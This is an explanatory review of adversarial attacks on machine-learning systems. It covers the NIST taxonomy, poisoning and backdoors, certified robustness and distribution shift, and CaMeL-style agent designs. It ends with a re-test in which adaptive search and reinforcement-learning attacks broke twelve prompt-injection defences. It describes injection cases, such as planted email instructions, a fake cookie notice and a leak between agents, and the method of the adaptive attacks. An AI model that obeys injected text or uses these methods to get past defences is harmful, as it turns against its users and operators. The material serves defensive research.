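# Adversarial attacks and robustness failures in deployed AI systems

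## Kinds of attack and kinds of change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Robustness is a wider idea, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) defines as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. Sometimes someone causes the change on purpose because they gain from the failure. Often nobody intends it, as when a camera lens gathers dust or shoppers buy different things in December. Because attackers search for weak spots, an error rate measured on ordinary inputs may be a fair guide to how a system will perform with a dusty lens but a very poor guide to how it will perform against fraudsters.

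Failures also differ in whether they occur in the model or in the deployed system. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The deployed system is the model together with the software, data sources, tools, filters and people around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords) in which several models examine the image of a page and human analysts review the uncertain cases. The analysts may still catch a page that confuses the models. Other parts of the system can also make a failure worse. A language model that only writes text can at worst write bad text, but the same model with access to a mailbox can send its contents to a stranger. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that some failures arise from interactions between components, which leaves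 it unclear when testing the model alone is enough to draw conclusions about the system.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores inputs, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Integrity attacks make the system give outputs that suit the attacker, availability attacks stop other people from getting useful service, and privacy attacks extract restricted information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's limits on how the system can be used.

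| Attack | What the attacker controls | When it enters | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to the model | In use | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, or the model's parameters or code | Training, including retraining after release | Integrity or availability, sometimes privacy |
| Privacy attack on training data | Queries to the model | In use | Privacy of the people in the data |
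| Model extraction | Queries to the model | In use | Confidentiality of the model |
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own messages to a language model | In use | Integrity or privacy |
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own messages to a language model | In use | The developer's limits on use |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, email or file that the model will read | In use | Integrity, availability or privacy, often at the user's expense |

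An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. US federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of an unemployment-benefit fraud.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Around 2016, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt what Gmail's spam filter was learning, so that later malicious mail would get through. Some poisoning degrades the model on everything. Targeted poisoning spoils its output on a few chosen cases, and a backdoor makes it misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker does not need to control the labels (the right answers attached to the training examples), because anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service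 that will label it. Tampering with a document store that a system searches before answering is a borderline case. NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection, but it makes at least as much sense to call it poisoning, since the false document stays in the store and can mislead every later user who asks the relevant question.

In a privacy attack on training data, the attacker queries a model to learn about the records it was trained on. One kind, membership inference, establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was included learns the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the record. Other attacks reconstruct the data itself. For example, language models sometimes complete a suitable opening phrase with a real person's email address or phone number.

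Model extraction also needs only queries, but the attacker uses them to copy the model. A rival firm might send a paid price-estimation service thousands of made-up houses and train its own model on the replies. The rival generally can't get an exact copy, only a model that behaves similarly. NIST classes extraction as a privacy attack and notes that it is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who holds a copy can study it at leisure and prepare evasion attacks on the original.

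The remaining classes of attack are possible because a large language model (LLM) receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as text in one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the decades-old flaw that lets an attacker type database commands into a web form. In a direct prompt injection, the user exploits this weakness. For example, a customer of an airline's chatbot might type instructions that override the airline's own and make the bot reveal its confidential set-up text. A jailbreak is user input that makes the model break its developer's rules, such as a role-play that draws out help the model would otherwise refuse to give. The two overlap a good deal, because a message that overrides the developer's instructions (an injection) can also draw out forbidden output (a jailbreak).

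In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the model will read. For example, an attacker might email someone whose AI assistant sorts the inbox, with an instruction to forward other messages to the attacker. The victim has done nothing unusual and may never see the text. The danger grows with agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its outputs through tools such as a browser. The 2025 taxonomy gives agents about half a page and describes security research on them as in its early stages, so it is probably most dated on this topic. NIST plans to update it annually.

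### The standard evasion problem

Most of the mathematics of the field concerns one version of evasion. Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here f is the model, so f(x′) is the label it gives the altered input. The double bars measure the size of the alteration, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The size depends on the norm chosen. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance over all values, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as a typical ℓ∞ limit, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. The picture usually looks the same to a person. The model is robust at x, for a given norm and ε, if no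 x′ within the limit changes the label.

This problem is convenient to attack for images because the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the limit if it falls outside, and repeats. The fixed limit also makes proofs of robustness possible, but it assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within ε of x. It is a proxy for whether the image still looks like, for example, a cat. Rando and colleagues call robustness within the limit necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

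The idea of a small perturbation fits text badly because text comes in discrete units and small edits can change its meaning completely. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that replaced a forbidden word with a picture of the word made of keyboard characters, which kept the prompt's meaning but made it look entirely different. The idea fits jailbreaks even less well. An attack on an image matters only if the altered image stays close to the original, since replacing a cat with a photograph of a dog proves nothing. But a developer wants no harmful output for any input, so a jailbreak has no x to stay close to and no sensible ε. There is often no clear y either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that judging success means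 comparing whole distributions of possible responses, since a model can answer one prompt in many ways.

A phishing page must load in a browser and fool a person, but its author can otherwise change it as much as he likes. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the commercial detector mentioned above had marked uncertain. The makers of these examples had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than solving an optimisation problem. The size of the change hardly matters for a web page that carries an indirect prompt injection, because the injected text can be long and can sit in a part of the page that the browser doesn't display.

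For physical objects, the formula limiting pixel changes excludes some attacks that work and allows some that don't. It rules out black and white stickers on a road sign because they change some pixels too much, yet researchers have used such stickers to fool sign classifiers, and a driver would still be able to read the sign. It also allows faint pixel patterns that a camera would fail to record at a different distance or in different light.

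### What the attacker knows

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Attackers' knowledge is usually divided into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send queries and read the replies. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

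White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. Most outsiders face something closer to black-box conditions, but these offer limited protection. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate gradients from how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between one label and another. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target. Such attacks often transfer because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries.

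Separately, an attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack comes from a fixed list and stays the same whatever defence is being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. A filter that blocks a hundred known jailbreaks will score perfectly against a list of those hundred, but the score gives almost no indication of whether it will stop someone who notices the filter and rewords the prompt. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, with knowledge of the defences made explicit. That seems too narrow, since someone with only query access can adapt by trial and error.

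### Three shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built and tested a model on and the data it receives in use. If x is the input and y is the outcome, P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual names for these shifts, and a survey, *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), gives examples.

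Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays fixed. In fraud detection, for example, this happens when people buy different things as the seasons change, but the probability that a given kind of purchase is fraudulent stays the same.

Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in P(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, fraud may become more or less common without looking any different. This can make a detector's alerts much less reliable. Suppose a detector flags 90% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, about 48% of its alerts are correct. If only one in 1,000 is, about 8% are correct, even though the model and its hit rate haven't changed.

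Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A small online purchase at night was once no sign of fraud, but now it often means that a thief is checking whether a stolen card works. Label shift also changes P(y|x), by Bayes' rule, but in concept drift the classes themselves change, so P(x|y) and P(y|x) both change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in what it is supposed to predict. P(x) may stay the same, in which case monitoring only the inputs will not reveal the drift.

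Researchers use these terms differently. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) note that security researchers commonly do the same, partly because the separate shifts are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. The narrow sense is worth keeping for risk work because different shifts need different remedies. A developer can often correct for label shift by moving the alarm threshold, but concept drift generally calls for new, correctly labeled examples, which take time and money to obtain.

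Attackers both cause drift and exploit it. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier findings that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until nothing detects the file. The classifier's training data then describes outdated malware. Alam and colleagues name the evolving behaviour of malware as the main driver of concept drift in their field. On two Android datasets, they found that models were less confident about malware than about harmless apps, which suggests that the malware was drifting more. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent, partly adversarial, and affecting both attacks and harmless background traffic. Retraining is the obvious response, but detectors that protect industrial plants often learn from data collected during operation,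 so an attacker who can feed them false sensor readings can poison the next version.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Risk exposure is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost, and different kinds of evidence help estimate different parts of this calculation. A proof can rule out every attack within its assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how often real attackers stay within them. Laboratory experiments can establish that an attack works and how its success varies with the defence or the attacker's budget. Time-ordered tests, which train on older data and test on newer data, measure how fast performance has decayed in the past. Red-team trials, in which authorised people or programs try to make a system fail, are good at finding weaknesses but can't reliably show that none remain, since a real attacker may have more time or luck. Tests on commercial products include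 the filters and other components around the model, but providers update their products without notice, so the results may soon be out of date. Records of real attacks are the best evidence of what attackers choose to do and what it costs, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Field studies of failures without an attacker can measure how often ordinary change causes failures and how large the losses are, though usually in one setting. As Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to others, and it can become outdated when the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

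## What can be proved about robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a model's answer to a particular input stays the same under every alteration within a stated limit. Testing can show only that the attacks tried all failed, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attackers have often broken defences that first looked sound. When the paper was written, exact proofs that analyse the network itself had worked only on networks of moderate size or smaller. The paper's method avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box.

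### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). The original classifier f labels each noisy copy, and g returns the most common label. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, it tends to mask the alteration.

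Certification takes two batches of noisy copies. A small batch, of 100 in the main experiments, picks out the leading label. A batch of 100,000 then measures that label's share of the vote, and a standard statistical formula turns this into p, a lower bound on the share that the label would get from unlimited copies. If p is more than one half, and all the other labels count as a single rival class, the certified radius is

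R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore about 0.64, so no alteration with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can change g's answer.

If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts too, and it may cover more of the places where f gives another label. Because the locations of those places are unknown, the proof assumes the worst case, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The original label's share of the vote then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 cuts the share from 90% to about 61%, and a shift of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, where the label loses its majority. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen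 and colleagues also prove that the vote alone cannot guarantee robustness over a larger radius.

The certified radius depends a good deal on the number of noisy copies. At the 99.9% confidence level used in the paper, 90 votes out of 100 support a p of only about 0.78 and a radius of 0.38, while 90,000 out of 100,000 support a radius of 0.63. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 can't certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ.

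On 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 correctly classified about 67% without an attack. It was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. Raising σ to 1 allowed certification to a radius of 3, but only for 12% of images, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44% because the noise hid so much of the picture. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but with that few copies g returned no label 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to push the vote towards a tie, so that g returns no label far more often.

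### What a certificate leaves out

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is small when colour values run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every value by 8/255, which across a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels adds up to an ℓ2 size of about 12. The certificate doesn't cover an attack of that size, even though a person might not notice it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, make the general point that an attacker can get outside a certificate by working in a different norm. Rotating a picture slightly can also take it outside the certified radius, because it changes many pixels.

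Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but the current label may already be wrong. An image that an attacker has altered can receive a certificate for the attacker's chosen label. In their extreme example, a classifier that returns the same label for every input with 75% of the vote certifies everything but is useless. Experimenters in a laboratory know the right labels and count only correct answers, which is how Cohen and colleagues arrived at 49%. In deployment, nobody has the right label for a new image, so a certificate can't show whether the image is clean. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal in deployment is a missing certificate. They would also restrict access to people the operator trusts, because an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for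 adversarial examples.

Most certificates also cover only evasion, not backdoors or model extraction. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other precautions, leaving them with "security theater".

Describing certificates better could address that last worry. The best argument for certificates is that they hold against attacks nobody has invented yet, which no test can guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will not change if the attacker must stay within the certified limit. They also accept that the radius can serve as a rough measure of how difficult or noticeable an attack would have to be, although this measure is less reliable when the attacker uses the certificates to guide the attack. Smoothing is also unusually flexible. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to poisoning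 attacks that change the labels on training examples.

In a risk estimate, certified accuracy is a lower bound on performance only if there is separate evidence that attackers will stay within the certified limit, and only for inputs like those in the test. People who make phishing pages, for example, have no reason to stay within that limit.

### Error after a shift

Whether a result on ImageNet photographs holds for the pictures that a deployed system receives is a question about distribution shift. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn in one setting and work in another, where labelled examples are scarce or absent. Let h be the classifier and H the class of all classifiers that its developers could have chosen. Their bound can be written as

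error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + D + λ

D measures the distance between the old and new settings using the classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives the full definition. The irreducible term λ (lambda) is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in H could achieve.

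Suppose a fraud detector was wrong about 2% of last year's payments. Among all the detectors its developers might have built, the pair whose disagreement rate changed most between the two years disagree on 1% of last year's payments and 16% of this year's, so D is 15 points. The best single detector would be wrong about 1% of payments in one year and 2% in the other, so λ is 3 points. Adding D and λ to last year's 2% error gives an upper bound of 20% on this year's error. If only one payment in 100 is fraudulent, this bound is of very little use, since a detector that never flags anything has an error of 1%.

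Only the old error is easy to measure. Developers can estimate D from unlabeled samples of the two settings, as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes, but before deployment there may be no samples of the new setting, and finding the largest gap over every pair is hard in practice. When H consists of large neural networks, it can be flexible enough to tell old inputs from new ones almost perfectly. If so, it is likely to contain a pair that agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones. D is then close to 1, and the bound permits any error.

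λ depends on the right answers in the new setting, and a developer with enough of those could simply measure the detector's error there. Concept drift can make λ large while D stays at zero, as when small purchases at night come to signal fraud without becoming more common. In such cases, as Ben-David put it in a passage that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes, no classifier does well in both settings, and training on old data alone offers no hope of a good one.

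Researchers often assume that λ is tiny and work on reducing D, for instance by training a network to represent old and new inputs similarly. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that λ was much higher for one well-known method of this kind than for the features of an ordinary pre-trained network. Making two settings look alike can apparently discard information that a classifier needs. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why a model may fail after a shift than for predicting how often it will.

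### Guarantees from the design of the system

These proofs are little help with an agent that reads its user's email. There is no sensible ε for an injected instruction, and the attacker writes the new inputs. An alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text and to limit what can happen when it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data, and it recommends the separation and containment that older computer systems use.

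CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a leading design of this kind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on the "dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model reads the request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

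If the notes contain an instruction to email the files to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a strange summary. The program has no step that emails a stranger, and nothing prompts the planner to add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value stored in a variable.

Altered values can still do harm, so CaMeL has a second layer. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value and tracks which other values it depends on. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these tags and dependencies against policies written in advance. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

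*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is, which is a great advantage over training a model to resist such text.

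### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes agents less flexible. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists, using the 112 tasks left after they removed 29 impossible ones. Running each agent under CaMeL, without any policies, lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures arose because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its planner anticipated. For some requests, such as "do what my manager's email asks", the planner can specify almost no steps in advance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41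 works, finds that most defences can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its task completion rate on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in an agent's data, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only reword prompts or filter text, as *ToolFence* (2026) reports, because the planner may have to rewrite a faulty program and the quarantined model may have to process several documents.

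Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because the planner must prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with many fallback steps, averaging 213 lines against 52 for AgentDojo tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. On the same 109 tasks, the first plan worked only 28% of the time. An operator would need a way to pick a working plan from the five to get near the higher figure.

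### Gaps in the guarantee

Control-flow integrity does not stop an attacker from misleading the agent within its plan. If an invoice gives a false account number, an agent following a plan to pay the invoice may pay the attacker unless a policy stops it. Foerster and colleagues call a related attack branch steering. Their planner included a step to find and dismiss any cookie notices that websites might show. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. They tried two extra checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and the other asking a second model, and found attacks that got past both. Policies are hard to write for such agents because the effect of "click at this point" depends on what is on the screen.

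The guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, for any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source, some user request breaks the guarantee.

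Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded on 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and on none with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may simply be too weak for GPT-5.5, and that adaptive attacks might do better. The proof about multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than its zero in the test. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote this paper and the one on computer use, so an independent replication of the costs would be welcome.

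A guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it, and CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking of data is sound. Garby and colleagues found two leaks. In one, a program starts with a flag that means "rich" and clears it if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, and a later step can send an email that reveals it. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of information, and enough retries can reveal an entire secret. An outsider doesn't write the planner's programs, so these leaks look more like gaps in the guarantee than ready-made attacks.

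As a replacement, Garby and colleagues offer a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs of its security theorems. The central theorem concerns noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change what a trusted observer sees, except by stopping the program from finishing. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two attacks presumably succeeded because the theorem and the benchmark use slightly different definitions of an attack. The language also has an explicit command for treating untrusted data as trusted, because real tasks sometimes require it.

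Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strict, since a useful agent has to let what it reads influence what it does. He compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and safeguards but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the twin lacks. He proves, again with computer-checked mathematics, that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. It also assumes that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which may not hold if an attacker adapts to the agent's replies. The rule is also severe, because if sending email is one of the tools removed, an assistant can't reply to an untrusted message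 after reading it.

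## Laboratory tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Many defences come with no proof that they work. A developer rewrites the prompt, trains the model on examples of attacks or adds a filter, then tests the result by attacking it in a laboratory. The outcome depends a good deal on who attacks and how hard they try.

### How a controlled test works

The tester first chooses a set of tasks. For an image classifier, these are pictures with known labels. For an agent, they may be scenarios from a benchmark such as AgentDojo. Each scenario combines a job the user wants done (such as listing the people invited to a meeting), a goal for the attacker (such as sending an email to an outsider) and a place in the data where the attacker can insert text. The tester then decides what the attacker can see, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success.

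For image attacks, the success rate is usually the share of images for which the attack finds a misclassified version within the limit ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an attack can do well at one value of ε and badly at another, so a curve of the model's accuracy over many values is more informative. Text attacks have no ε, but their success rate similarly depends on the number of attempts allowed. An attack that works once in 100 independent attempts will look harmless in a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300.

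Testers also have to run the same attack against the undefended system, because the model might have ignored it anyway. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that a small agent working on office tasks followed none of the planted instructions, with or without a defence. In one task that they traced, the agent had read the instruction and carried on answering the user's question. A test on those tasks alone would have given the defence a perfect score even though it made no difference.

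A test that uses an adaptive attack needs a separate attacker for the undefended system. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test that trains a separate attacking model against each version of the target, defended and undefended.

### How image defences failed

This problem first appeared in research on image classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recount that leading conferences regularly published defences against adversarial images, which other researchers then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for instance, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences only obscured the gradient that standard attacks follow. The model's errors remained, and an attacker could find them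 by estimating the gradient another way.

A classifier trained on a fixed batch of adversarial images learned to resist little beyond that batch. Computing new attacks against the current model throughout training worked, but it made the classifier robust only to the kinds of attack used.

An attack such as projected gradient descent takes little computation and runs automatically, so researchers could assemble standard suites of attacks. Croce and Hein published one in 2020, an ensemble of varied attacks with no settings to tune. It made a defence less likely to appear robust just because its inventor had run a single attack badly.

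Running an attack badly is still easy. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, AttackBench, compares 102 attacks on nine networks and allows each attack the same number of queries. It scores each attack by how close it comes, over a range of ε, to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, one strong attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of times the attack restarts. A developer who used the weaker version could think a model is much more robust than it is.

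These methods worked poorly on language models. Gradients do not reliably predict the effect of a change in wording, and one well-known attack needs 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Without a reliable attack that needed little computation, most researchers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran a generic attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

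### The twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published a re-test of 12 defences. Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted data so the model can tell it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data, and RPO adds a protective passage found by optimisation. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that scan text for attacks.

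Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call, because it presumably came from an instruction in the data.

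In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores its effect on the target and uses the best attempts to propose better ones. In the search version, a language model writes eight candidates at a time. The program inserts each one into the scenario's data, runs the agent and records its actions. A second model also rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result wouldn't show whether the attempts were improving. The program keeps the best attempts of several different kinds, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early, and shows the first model a selection of them before the next round. Each scenario gets up to 800 queries.

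The reinforcement-learning version also updates the attacking model's parameters, so the model gets better at attacking that particular defence. It makes five attempts per session and runs 32 sessions for each test case. The researchers used a gradient attack only on RPO.

Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attack on Data Sentinel had to make the target model do a different task from the one assigned, such as detecting spam instead of classifying a text's sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

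Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The benchmark's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search raised it to 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the researchers measured attack success rates as low as 1% with static attacks and above 95% with the search.

| Model | Added defence | User's tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
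|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
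| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign training | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

The 1% static rate for the prompting defences came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which had a static rate of only 5% by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely lowered the static rate, so a comparison with the undefended model would have shown its weakness without any adaptive attack. The search did worse against GPT-5 Mini, reaching 47% with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise those rates, but they didn't test this. GPT-5 Mini is also the clearest case of a misleading static score, because its static rate was zero with no added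 defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Some defences increased the number of queries an attack needed. MetaSecAlign's training raised the median from 14 to 37, and PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46 on Gemini. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, with an attack success rate of 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many of its user's tasks with it on. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to reduce false alarms to an acceptable level. They still consider detectors useful as one layer of defence because they block unsophisticated attacks.

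### Human attackers

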